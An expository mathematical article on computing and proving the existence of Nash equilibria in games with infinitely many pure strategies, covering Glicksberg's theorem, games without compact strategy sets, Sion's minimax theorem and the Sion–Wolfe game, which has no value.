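# Computing Nash equilibria in games with infinitely many pure strategies

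## Pure strategies, mixed strategies and equilibrium when choices are infinite

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the choices of others as well as their own. A game has a set of players, each with a set of options and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' choices. Each player tries to maximize their own payoff and chooses without seeing the others' choices. A single option is called a pure strategy, and a strategy profile lists one strategy for each player.

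An infinite game is a game in which at least one player has infinitely many pure strategies. Rock-paper-scissors is finite because each player has only three, but in many real decisions the choice is a quantity. Ganzfried (2020), in *Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Games*, gives amounts of time, money and space as typical cases, along with computer billiards, where a shot is a vector of real numbers for the position, angle and speed of the cue. Wang, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *DiffNash*, add firms that set production levels and defenders who decide where to place their guards.

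Many authors write "continuous game" instead of "infinite game", and they use the phrase in a narrow sense or a broad one. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2007) uses the narrow sense, in which a game has finitely many players, compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. A set of numbers or vectors is compact if it is bounded and contains its own boundary, like the interval from -1 to 1 with both endpoints included. Payoffs are continuous if a small enough change in the choices changes them as little as one likes. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) restricts the term further, to games between two players with opposed interests. Ganzfried uses it broadly, without requiring continuous payoffs, and Wang and colleagues require only that payoffs be bounded and regular enough to have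 averages. From here on, "continuous game" has the narrow sense, for any finite number of players, and "infinite game" covers the rest as well, because the main theorem on the existence of equilibria holds only for the narrow class.

### Mixed strategies and expected payoff

A footballer who always shoots penalties to the same side will soon face a goalkeeper who always dives there. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses this example and the tennis serve to explain that players randomise because committing to one movement makes them predictable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies.

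With three options, a mixed strategy is three probabilities that add up to 1. On an interval, probabilities for single points are not enough to describe a mixed strategy. A player who draws a number uniformly from [-1, 1] gives probability zero to every individual number but probability 1/4 to the interval from 0 to 0.5. A mixed strategy on an infinite set therefore assigns probabilities to sets of pure strategies, and is formally a Borel probability measure. A pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on one point.

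The support of a mixed strategy is the smallest closed set of pure strategies to which it gives probability 1. If a player chooses 1 with probability 0.78 and -1 with probability 0.22, the support is the two-point set {-1, 1}. The support of a uniform draw from a closed interval is the whole interval.

Suppose one player uses the mixed strategy p, the other uses q, and they randomise independently. If u(x, y) is the first player's payoff when the pure choices are x and y, that player's expected payoff is the integral

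U(p, q) = ∫∫ u(x, y) dp(x) dq(y).

When both supports are finite, the integral is a sum of the payoffs u(x, y), each multiplied by the probability of x and the probability of y. Kroupa and Votroubek (2021), in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, note that the expected payoff can be evaluated effectively only in special cases such as this one. With more than two players, the definition is the same, with one integral per player.

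### Best responses, equilibrium and value

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Taken literally, this definition requires a comparison with every probability distribution a player might switch to. Pure deviations are in fact enough. Write U(x, q) for the expected payoff of the pure strategy x against q. Then

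U(p, q) = ∫ U(x, q) dp(x),

so the payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of pure ones, and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. If no pure deviation helps, no mixture of them helps either. Peng and Peng (2026), in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, build this into their definition: they demand the inequality for pure deviations only, and the inequality for mixed ones follows. In a continuous game a highest value of U(x, q) always exists, so every mixed strategy of the opponent has a pure best response.

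The same averaging argument also helps in finding equilibria by hand. If a player's mixed strategy is a best response in a continuous game, every pure strategy in its support must be a best response too, since otherwise the average payoff would be below the maximum. A player who mixes in equilibrium is therefore indifferent among the pure strategies in the support.

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. A single function u then describes it, with one player (the maximiser) trying to raise u and the other (the minimiser) trying to lower it. The lower value of the game is the largest expected payoff that the maximiser can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The upper value is the smallest ceiling to which the minimiser can hold the maximiser. In symbols, for a continuous game,

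lower value = max over p of min over q of U(p, q),
upper value = min over q of max over p of U(p, q).

The lower value never exceeds the upper value. If the two are equal, that number is the value of the game. They are always equal in a continuous zero-sum game, and a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the maximiser's strategy guarantees at least the value and the minimiser's strategy holds the maximiser to at most the value.

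A guessing game in Parrilo's *Polynomial games and sum of squares optimization* shows how randomising can help a player. The maximiser picks x and the minimiser picks y, both in [-1, 1], and the payoff is (x - y)², so the minimiser wants to match x. With a pure strategy, the maximiser can guarantee only 0, because the minimiser may pick the same number. The minimiser can keep the payoff to at most 1 by choosing y = 0, and no other single number does as well. If the maximiser instead chooses -1 or 1 with equal probability, the expected payoff is 1 + y², which is at least 1 whatever y is. Randomising therefore raises the maximiser's guaranteed expected payoff from 0 to 1, which matches the minimiser's upper bound, so the value of the game is 1.

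Algorithms usually compute approximate equilibria. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. The exploitability of a strategy profile is the most any one player could gain this way, so it is the smallest ε for which the profile is an ε-equilibrium. It is zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

### An equilibrium checked by hand

The following game also comes from Parrilo, and Adam and colleagues later used it as a test case for an algorithm. Both players choose a number in [-1, 1], x for the maximiser and y for the minimiser, and the payoff is

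u(x, y) = 5xy - 2x² - 2xy² - y.

The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, which we can show by finding the minimiser's best response to each x. As a function of y, the payoff is -2x·y² + (5x - 1)·y - 2x².

- If x is positive, this parabola opens downward, so its minimum lies at an endpoint. The difference u(x, 1) - u(x, -1) equals 2(5x - 1), so the minimiser prefers y = -1 when x is above 0.2 and y = 1 when x is below 0.2.
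- If x = 0, the payoff is -y, and y = 1 is best.
- If x is negative, the parabola opens upward, but its lowest point lies at y = 5/4 - 1/(4x), which is greater than 1. Again y = 1 is best.

A pure equilibrium would therefore need y = 1 or y = -1. Against y = 1 the payoff is 3x - 2x² - 1, which is largest at x = 0.75, but the minimiser would then switch to y = -1, cutting the payoff from 0.125 to -5.375. Against y = -1 the payoff is 1 - 7x - 2x², which is largest on the interval at x = -1, but the minimiser would then switch to y = 1, cutting the payoff from 6 to -6, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

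By the indifference rule, the minimiser will mix between y = 1 and y = -1 only if both give the same payoff, which happens only at x = 0.2. For a mixed equilibrium, x = 0.2 must also be optimal for the maximiser. Let m be the average of y under the minimiser's mixture. Since y² = 1 at both points, the expected payoff is 5mx - 2x² - 2x - m, and its slope at x = 0.2 is 5m - 2.8. The slope is zero when m = 0.56, so the minimiser plays y = 1 with probability 0.78 and y = -1 with probability 0.22.

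Checking the result takes two lines, because only pure deviations matter. If the maximiser plays x = 0.2, the payoff is

u(0.2, y) = -0.08 - 0.4y²,

which is never below -0.48 and reaches -0.48 at y = 1 and y = -1. If the minimiser plays the mixture, the expected payoff is

0.8x - 2x² - 0.56 = -0.48 - 2(x - 0.2)²,

which is never above -0.48 and reaches it only at x = 0.2. Neither player can improve, and the value of the game is -0.48. Here only the minimiser needs to randomise. With a single number the minimiser could hold the payoff to about -0.09 at best, by playing y close to 0.21.

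Papers define exploitability differently, so their figures may not be comparable. Suppose that, near this equilibrium, the maximiser plays 0.25 and the minimiser plays 1 and -1 with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The expected payoff is -0.5. The maximiser could raise it to about -0.469 by moving to x = 0.125, a gain of 0.031. The minimiser could lower it to -0.875 by always playing -1, a gain of 0.375. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) defines exploitability as the larger gain, 0.375. Other authors add the gains, which gives 0.406. Wang and colleagues call that sum the Nash gap, and Kubíček and colleagues call it NashConv but note that some people call it exploitability. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) defines exploitability as the average of the gains, here 0.203.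 An older definition for zero-sum games, which Ganzfried also records, measures how far each strategy's guarantee falls short of the value and takes the larger shortfall. Here that is 0.395, because x = 0.25 guarantees only -0.875. All four measures are zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Adam and colleagues prove that in a continuous zero-sum game the payoff of any ε-equilibrium lies within ε of the value. However, a payoff close to the value does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium. In the example, the payoff of -0.5 is only 0.02 away from the value, yet one player can gain 0.375 by switching strategies.

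### Three difficulties

An infinite game may have no equilibrium. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Irving Glicksberg extended the result to continuous games in 1952. Outside that class there is no general guarantee. In Ganzfried's test case, a version of the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide a budget over several battlefields, and the player who commits sufficiently more to a battlefield wins it. An arbitrarily small shift of resources can turn a win into a draw, so the payoffs are discontinuous and Glicksberg's theorem does not apply. An equilibrium might still exist, but proving that requires a separate argument.

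Even when an equilibrium exists, it may be impossible to write down. A computer can store a mixed strategy on a finite set as a list of probabilities, but no finite list can describe every distribution over an interval. Some continuous games have only equilibria with infinite support. Stein and colleagues cite one whose payoffs are simple ratios of polynomials. Each player's only equilibrium strategy in that game is the Cantor measure, which has no density even though it gives no single point positive probability. When the support is finite, a method still has to find its few points in a continuum, as Kroupa and Votroubek point out. This was easy in the polynomial game because the curvature of the payoff pushed the minimiser to the endpoints. Wang and colleagues argue that with many dimensions, equilibrium play may require distributions with several separate peaks, which common neural-network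 strategies fail to represent.

Finding a best response is an optimisation problem. In a finite game, a player can compute the expected payoff of every pure strategy and pick the highest. In an infinite game, the player must find the global maximum of U(x, q) over all x, because stopping at a lower peak can make a profile look like an equilibrium when it is not. For the polynomial game this meant finding the top of one parabola, but in general it can be as hard as any optimisation problem. Parrilo shows this with a game whose payoff does not depend on one of the players, where solving the game is the same task as maximising a function. Measuring exploitability is hard for the same reason, because it requires a best response for every player. Wang and colleagues consider this too much computation to repeat at each step of their algorithm, so they track its progress on a game of competing firms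 by measuring the distance to an equilibrium they can derive on paper. Kroupa and Votroubek instead assume that each player has an oracle, a procedure that solves the best-response problem to global optimality, and restrict their experiments to games where such a procedure is available.

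## Why compact choices and continuous payoffs guarantee an equilibrium

The existence theorem for continuous games comes from Glicksberg's *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952).

### From finite games to continuous games

Glicksberg's theorem reaches the same conclusion as Nash's theorem for finite games, but from weaker premises. Suppose that

- the game has finitely many players,
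- each player's set of pure strategies is non-empty and compact, and
- each player's payoff is a continuous function of all the players' choices together.

Then the game has at least one Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

Nash's theorem is the special case of Glicksberg's theorem in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. A finite set is always compact, and every payoff function on finite sets is continuous because no option has other options arbitrarily close to it. In *Nearly Compact and Continuous Games*, Harris, Stinchcombe and Zame (2005) describe Glicksberg's theorem as making two linked changes to Nash's, replacing finiteness with compact sets and continuous payoffs, and lists of probabilities with probability measures.

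Glicksberg's theorem requires each payoff to be continuous in all players' choices together, not just in each choice separately. For example, the function 2xy/(x² + y²), with the value 0 at x = y = 0, is continuous in x for each fixed y and in y for each fixed x. But it equals 1 wherever x = y ≠ 0, so it is discontinuous at the origin, and the theorem does not cover a game with this payoff.

The zero-sum case is older. According to *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026), Jean Ville proved it in 1938 for continuous payoffs when each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. Glicksberg obtained the version for any compact strategy sets as a corollary.

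### Weak convergence

The most direct proof solves a sequence of finite games and takes a limit of their equilibria, which requires defining limits of mixed strategies. A sequence of mixed strategies p₁, p₂, … converges weakly to p if, for every continuous function f on the strategy set, the average of f under pₖ approaches the average of f under p.

Suppose a player chooses the number 1/k for certain, with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These strategies converge weakly to choosing 0 for certain, even though none of them gives 0 any probability. A stricter measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two strategies give to the same set. The strategies do not converge by that measure, because their distance from the limit is always 1, the maximum. Finite mixtures can also converge weakly to infinite ones. For example, a uniform draw from the points 0, 1/k, 2/k,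 …, 1 converges weakly to a uniform draw from the interval [0, 1].

Kroupa and Votroubek measure how far apart two mixed strategies are with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one mixed strategy into the other. The distance between playing 1/k for certain and playing 0 for certain is 1/k. On a compact strategy set, a sequence of mixed strategies converges weakly exactly when its Wasserstein distance to the limit shrinks to zero.

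The proof uses two facts. If the strategy set is compact, every sequence of mixed strategies has a subsequence that converges weakly to a mixed strategy. If the payoffs are also continuous, expected payoffs converge along with the strategies. The second fact holds because a continuous payoff on compact sets lies within any chosen error of a finite sum of products f(x)g(y), an approximation that Peng and Peng also use. When the players randomise independently, the expected value of each product is the average of f times the average of g, and both averages converge by the definition of weak convergence.

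### The proof by finer grids

Suppose two players have compact strategy sets X and Y, and let U(p, q) be the first player's expected payoff when they play the mixed strategies p and q. The argument for more players is the same but needs more notation.

Because X and Y are compact, for each k we can choose a finite grid in each set so that every point of the set lies within 1/k of a grid point. If the players may use only grid points, the game is finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium (pₖ, qₖ). Both pₖ and qₖ are also mixed strategies of the original game. Since X and Y are compact, some subsequence of these pairs converges weakly to a pair (p, q).

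It remains to show that (p, q) is an equilibrium of the original game. Let x be any pure strategy of the first player. Every grid contains a point xₖ within 1/k of x, and the first player could have switched to it in the grid game, so

U(xₖ, qₖ) ≤ U(pₖ, qₖ).

Along the subsequence, xₖ approaches x, qₖ converges to q and pₖ converges to p. Continuity of the payoff then carries both sides to their limits, which gives

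U(x, q) ≤ U(p, q).

No pure deviation helps the first player, and by the same argument none helps the second. Only pure deviations need checking, so (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium.

The polynomial game with payoff 5xy - 2x² - 2xy² - y illustrates the proof. The maximiser's equilibrium choice is x = 0.2, which is not on the grids with steps 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so on each grid the maximiser mixes the two neighbouring points.

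| Grid step | Maximiser's strategy | Probability of y = 1 | Value of the grid game | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 (0.6), 0.5 (0.4) | 0.8 | -0.6 | 0.125 |
| 1/4 | 0 (0.2), 0.25 (0.8) | 0.75 | -0.5 | 0.031 |
| 1/8 | 0.125 (0.4), 0.25 (0.6) | 0.775 | -0.4875 | 0.008 |
| limit | 0.2 (1) | 0.78 | -0.48 | 0 |

The maximiser's probabilities oscillate without converging, but the two points both converge to 0.2, which is enough for weak convergence.

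Without continuity, the last step can fail even on a compact set. Khan and colleagues give two ways this can happen. The equilibrium payoffs may not approach the payoff at the limit, or the payoff of a deviation may jump upward there. Suppose a single player chooses x in [0, 1] and earns x, except that x = 1 earns 0. On each grid, the best choice is the last point before 1. These choices converge to 1 as the grid gets finer, but choosing 1 earns 0, the lowest payoff in the full game.

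Glicksberg's proof does not use grids. It assigns to each profile (p, q) the set of all pairs of best responses to it. An equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set. Shizuo Kakutani had proved in 1941 that suitable set-valued maps in finitely many dimensions have such a point. The mixed strategies on an infinite set need infinitely many dimensions, so Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to cover them. Compactness and continuity guarantee that every set of best responses is non-empty and that limits of best responses are best responses to the limiting profile. Neither proof gives a practical algorithm. The fixed-point argument does not show how to find the fixed point, and a grid with step 1/k in d dimensions needs on the order of k^d points. Peng and Peng study a different obstacle to making the theorem constructive, which is the set of axioms its proof requires.

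### Two games without compact choices

In the game "name the larger number", two players each write down a positive integer. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, and a tie pays 0. Abraham Wald analysed this game in 1945, and these payoffs appear in *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies* (2011). The payoffs are bounded, and they are continuous because different integers are at least 1 apart, but the set of positive integers is not compact.

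Without compactness a player may be able to approach a guarantee without reaching it, so the lower value is now the least upper bound of what the maximiser can guarantee, and the upper value is the matching bound for the minimiser. The probabilities in any mixed strategy of the maximiser add up to 1, so for every δ > 0 there is a number N that the maximiser exceeds with probability less than δ. If the minimiser names N + 1, the maximiser's expected payoff is below -(1 - δ) + δ = -1 + 2δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, no strategy guarantees the maximiser more than -1, so the lower value is -1. By symmetry the upper value is +1. Holzman (2025), in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games*, scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0, gets a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1, and notes that this is the widest possible gap.

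The game also has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. If a pair of strategies gives the maximiser an expected payoff of v, the maximiser can gain almost 1 - v by switching, and the minimiser can gain almost 1 + v. These amounts add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, and every profile has an exploitability of at least 1.

Capping the numbers at n hides the problem. Both players then name n and tie, so the value is 0 for every n. But as n grows, the strategies "name n with certainty" have no weakly convergent subsequence, because all the probability eventually lies above any fixed bound.

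Now let a single player choose x in [0, 1), the interval without its right endpoint, and earn x. No choice is a best response, because (1 + x)/2 always earns more than x. But a player who chooses 1 - ε cannot gain more than ε by moving, so the game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

The difference between the two games appears when the missing endpoint is added. In the one-player game, giving x = 1 the payoff 1 keeps the payoff continuous, so Glicksberg's theorem applies to the enlarged game. The equilibrium is x = 1, and points just below it earn almost as much. The larger number game also fits inside [0, 1) if each player writes 1 - 1/n instead of n. It is just as unsolvable there, so the difference is not due to the integers being unbounded. No payoff for the pair (1, 1) can make this game continuous, because as both players approach 1, the payoff stays at +1 if the first player keeps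 one step ahead and at -1 if the second does.

Harris and colleagues studied a general form of this distinction. Their condition is that, for every ε > 0, one can sort each player's pure strategies into finitely many classes so that exchanging strategies within classes changes no payoff by more than ε. Taking one strategy from each class then gives a finite game, and any equilibrium of that game is an ε-equilibrium of the original. The one-player game meets this condition with slices of width ε. The larger number game does not, because any finite sorting leaves each player with an infinite class, and choices from two infinite classes of integers always include both wins and losses for the first player. Khan and colleagues report that Harris and colleagues proved that every game meeting the condition is equivalent to one with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, once strategies with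 identical consequences are merged.

In some two-player games, every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other. Holzman proved that such a game and all the smaller games made by deleting pure strategies from it each have equal lower and upper values exactly when none of these games is a copy of the larger number game. Steve Hanneke, Roi Livni and Shay Moran had proved this earlier under an extra condition on the game's complexity. When the two values are equal, each player has strategies that come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing that value, but may have none that guarantees it exactly.

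### When a pure equilibrium exists

A related theorem guarantees an equilibrium in pure strategies, but under stronger assumptions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solution Concepts* (2024) credits it to Gerard Debreu, Ky Fan and Glicksberg, all in 1952. Each strategy set must be non-empty, compact and convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Each payoff must be continuous in all choices and quasi-concave in the player's own choice. A payoff is quasi-concave in a player's choice if, for every level, the choices that earn at least that level form a convex set. When the choice is a single number, this means that the payoff never rises again after it has started to fall.

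Two firms that choose quantities x and y in [0, 1] and sell at the price 1 - x - y satisfy these conditions if production is free. The first firm earns x(1 - x - y), a downward parabola in x, and the second earns y(1 - x - y). Their best responses are (1 - y)/2 and (1 - x)/2, so x = y = 1/3 is a pure equilibrium. In the polynomial game, the minimiser's payoff against x = 0.2 is 0.08 + 0.4y², which is not quasi-concave because it is lowest in the middle and highest at both ends. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

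Glicksberg's theorem for mixed strategies does not assume that payoffs are quasi-concave or that strategy sets are convex, because randomising provides both properties. A mixture of mixed strategies is itself a mixed strategy, so the set of mixed strategies is convex even if the players have only two options. A player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, and therefore quasi-concave. If each mixed strategy is treated as a single choice, the resulting game meets all the conditions for a pure equilibrium, which is a mixed equilibrium of the original game. The MIT notes derive Nash's theorem this way.

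### Zero-sum games outside the theorem

A zero-sum game can be guaranteed an equilibrium even if its payoff is not fully continuous. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at a point is never below a value that it approaches nearby, so it can jump up at an isolated point but not down. Lower semicontinuity is the reverse. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) gives the main result on pure strategies, which Maurice Sion proved in 1958. If the strategy sets are compact and convex, a pure equilibrium exists when the payoff is quasi-concave (one hump) and upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's choice, and quasi-convex (one valley) and lower semicontinuous in the minimiser's.

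Sion also showed by example that the semicontinuity conditions matter. The maximiser chooses x and the minimiser chooses y, both in [0, 1]. The payoff is 1 if x = 0 and y ≤ 1/2, or if x = 1 and y > 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The maximiser can win against any known y, and the minimiser can prevent a win against any known x, so there is no pure equilibrium. Only one condition fails, and only at the point x = 0, y = 1/2, where the payoff is 1 but drops to 0 as soon as y exceeds 1/2. A mixed equilibrium still exists. If each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected payoff is 1/2 and neither can improve on it.

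With mixed strategies, the payoff no longer needs to be hump-shaped in one player's choice and valley-shaped in the other's, and the strategy sets no longer need to be convex, for the same reason as before. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2017), in *Solutions for Zero-Sum Two-Player Games with Noncompact Decision Sets and Unbounded Payoffs*, cite the resulting theorem from a book by Jean-François Mertens, Sylvain Sorin and Shmuel Zamir. The theorem requires compact strategy sets and a payoff that is bounded from above or below, upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's choice and lower semicontinuous in the minimiser's. The game then has a value, and both players have mixed strategies that achieve it. This covers the zero-sum game with payoff 2xy/(x² + y²), which Glicksberg's theorem does not cover.

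Sion's minimax theorem does not cover contests in which the higher number wins. Suppose two players choose x and y from [0, 1], and the first player's payoff is 1 if x is higher and -1 if y is higher. At a tie below 1, upper semicontinuity in x would require a payoff of at least 1, because x can move slightly above y. Lower semicontinuity in y would require at most -1, because y can move slightly above x. No tie-breaking rule satisfies both. This contest still has an equilibrium, in which both players choose 1, but Sion and Philip Wolfe built a discontinuous game on a square that has no value even in mixed strategies.

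Some zero-sum games have a value even when strategy sets are not compact. Khan and colleagues credit Wald with proving that approximate equilibria exist if one player has finitely many options and the other has one option for each whole number. That result does not cover the larger number game, because both players have infinitely many options. The one-player game on [0, 1) amounts to a zero-sum game against an opponent with a single option, which is why it has a value of 1 but no strategy that achieves it.

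If both players' choice sets are unbounded, some condition has to make extreme choices unattractive. Feinberg and colleagues keep the semicontinuity conditions and require that, for at least one choice by the opponent, the options that keep a player's loss below any given level form a compact set. Unbounded payoffs can also leave an expected payoff undefined, as infinity minus infinity. They therefore require that, if a player's mixed strategy leaves the expected payoff undefined against one reply by the opponent, some other reply must give that player an infinite loss. Under these conditions both players have optimal strategies.

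Feinberg and colleagues apply this to a game in which two players choose non-negative numbers a and b, and the first pays the second a polynomial in a - b. The outcome depends on the polynomial.

- If the payment is d, both players choose 0, which is a pure equilibrium.
- If the payment is -d, each player wants a larger number without limit, and there is no equilibrium.
- If the payment is d³ - d, there is no pure equilibrium but there is a mixed one. For the first player, choosing a instead of 0 raises the payment by a(a² - 3ab + 3b² - 1), which is at least a(a²/4 - 1) whatever b is. Any a above 2 is therefore worse than 0, and the same holds for b by symmetry. Both players can ignore everything outside [0, 2], where Glicksberg's theorem applies.

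Another approach keeps the game unchanged and enlarges the set of mixed strategies. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability of an infinite list of separate options is the sum of their individual probabilities. If additivity is required only for finitely many options at a time, a player of the larger number game can use a "distribution" that gives each integer probability 0 and the set of all integers probability 1. The argument for the lower value of -1 then fails, because the player exceeds every fixed N with probability 1.

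Expected payoffs may become ambiguous with such strategies. If both players use them, then for each fixed number of the first player, the second player's number is larger with probability 1, which gives the first player an expected payoff of -1. Fixing the second player's number first gives +1. Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva (2017), in *Zero-sum games with charges*, prove that a zero-sum game with bounded payoffs has a value if both players compute expected payoffs in the same order, though the value can depend on the order. Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in strategies of this kind, with no condition on the strategy sets or on continuity. They single out the equilibria that arise as limits of equilibria in finite games. In the larger number game, the equilibria of the cut-off games, where both players choose n, have such a limit, with payoff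 0, and any fixed integer loses to it with probability 1. No computer can play this strategy, because any program that outputs a random integer does so with ordinary, countably additive probabilities.

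## When payoffs jump: games with no equilibrium

The game that Sion and Wolfe published in 1957 has bounded payoffs and compact strategy sets, but it has no equilibrium and, below a certain ε, no ε-equilibrium either. Two players choose numbers from [0, 1], x for the maximiser and y for the minimiser. The payoff to the maximiser is

- 1 if y < x or y > x + 1/2,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,
- -1 if x < y < x + 1/2.

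So the minimiser wins by choosing the higher number, as long as the lead is less than 1/2. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) note in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* that the game also describes a Colonel Blotto contest with two battlefields and a head start for one player.

### What each player can guarantee

Suppose the maximiser chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. The table gives the payoff for every possible reply.

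| Minimiser's choice | Against 0 | Against 1/2 | Against 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 < y < 1/2 | -1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| y = 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 < y < 1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| y = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The maximiser therefore guarantees 1/3. In Sion and Wolfe's mixture, the minimiser chooses 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7.

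| Maximiser's choice | Against 1/4 | Against 1/2 | Against 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 0 < x < 1/4 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| x = 1/4 | 0 | -1 | 1 | 2/7 |
| 1/4 < x < 1/2 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| x = 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| 1/2 < x < 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1/7 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |

This mixture holds the maximiser to 3/7. Neither player can close the gap between 1/3 and 3/7 by choosing a better mixture, so the game has no value.

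Suppose the maximiser uses any mixed strategy, and a is the probability it gives to numbers below 1/2. If the minimiser replies with 1, the maximiser wins only with numbers below 1/2, so the expected payoff is at most a. If the minimiser replies with a number slightly below 1/2, the minimiser wins against everything lower and loses to everything higher. As this reply approaches 1/2, the probability between them shrinks to zero, so the expected payoff approaches (1 - a) - a = 1 - 2a. When a is at most 1/3, the reply 1 holds the payoff to at most 1/3. When a is larger, 1 - 2a is below 1/3, so a reply close enough to 1/2 also holds the payoff below 1/3. The lower value is therefore exactly 1/3.

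Now take any mixed strategy of the minimiser. Let b be the probability of numbers below 1/2, c the probability of 1/2 itself, d that of numbers strictly between 1/2 and 1, and e that of 1. The maximiser has three useful replies:

- choosing 1 earns b + c + d,
- choosing 0 earns at least d + e - b,
- choosing a number slightly below 1/2 earns as close as we like to b + e - c - d.

Weighting these amounts by 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 gives (3b + 3c + 5d + 3e)/7, which is at least 3/7 because the four probabilities add up to 1. At least one of the three replies therefore earns at least 3/7 or comes arbitrarily close to it, so the upper value is exactly 3/7.

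The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/21. Suppose a pair of mixed strategies gives the expected payoff v. By the two arguments above, the maximiser can gain at least 3/7 - v by switching, or come arbitrarily close to that gain, and the minimiser can likewise gain at least v - 1/3. The two gains add up to at least 3/7 - 1/3 = 2/21, so one of them is at least 1/21.

This bound is exact. Let the minimiser use the mixture above, and let the maximiser choose 0 with probability 1/3, 1/2 with probability 1/6 and 1 with probability 1/2. The expected payoff is 8/21. The best the maximiser can do by switching is 9/21, and the best the minimiser can do is 7/21, so each can gain exactly 1/21.

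### Why both players want to be just under 1/2

If both numbers are below 1/2, the lead is less than 1/2, so the higher number wins. That part of the square is the larger number game again, since there is no highest number below 1/2.

Choosing 1/2 itself does not solve the problem for either player. It only ties with x = 0 for the minimiser and with y = 1 for the maximiser, while a number slightly below 1/2 wins in both cases. Each player therefore wants the highest number under 1/2, and a player who knows the other's mixed strategy can always pick one that is almost certainly higher than any number the other draws there. The gap between the two values is only 2/21, compared with 2 in the larger number game, because the players also have useful choices outside this region.

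The failure depends on the exact number 1/2. Aspect and Ewerhart replace 1/2 in the payoff rule with a number α. The game has a value of 1/3 if α lies between 1/2 and 1, and a value of 1/2 if α lies between 1/3 and 1/2. An arbitrarily small change in the rule therefore gives the game a value, which depends on the direction of the change.

Changing a single payoff also gives the game an equilibrium. Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, set the payoff at x = 1, y = 0 to 0 instead of 1. Both players choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each is then an equilibrium with payoff 1/3. In the original game, this mixture does not let the minimiser hold the payoff to 1/3, because x = 1 earns 2/3 against it. With the new payoff, x = 1 earns 1/3, like every other x. The jumps along the lines y = x and y = x + 1/2 remain, so they alone do not explain why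 the original game has no equilibrium.

### Finite grids can give the wrong answer

Aspect and Ewerhart solved the Sion–Wolfe game on finer and finer grids, restricting both players to the points 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, as in the grid proof of Glicksberg's theorem.

If n is even, 1/2 is a grid point and the original payoffs carry over directly. If n is odd, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so the ties at y = x + 1/2 disappear. One can approximate them in several ways. For n = 9, for example, the values of y − x closest to 1/2 are 4/9 and 5/9, and either or both could count as ties. All these rules approach the original payoff rule as n grows.

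| Grid | Which leads count as ties, apart from equal numbers | Value of the grid game |
|---|---|---|
| n even | exactly 1/2 | 2/5 |
| n odd | none (original payoffs) | 3/7 |
| n odd | the nearest leads on both sides of 1/2 | 2/5 |
| n odd | only the nearest lead above 1/2, which helps the minimiser | 1/3 |
| n odd | only the nearest lead below 1/2, which helps the maximiser | 1/2 |

These values do not change with n once n is at least 4, so the table also gives the limits. One limit equals the lower value, one equals the upper value and two lie strictly between them. The limit of 1/2 lies above the interval from 1/3 to 3/7, so the maximiser seems to get more than the minimiser needs to concede. This happens because the tie rule amounts to using an α slightly below 1/2, and every game with such an α has the value 1/2.

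The calculation does not converge on even grids, although it might appear to because the value is 2/5 every time. The optimal strategies show this. Let h be the last grid point below 1/2. On an even grid, the maximiser's only optimal strategy is to choose 0, h and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The minimiser's only optimal strategy is to choose h, 1/2 and 1 with the same probabilities.

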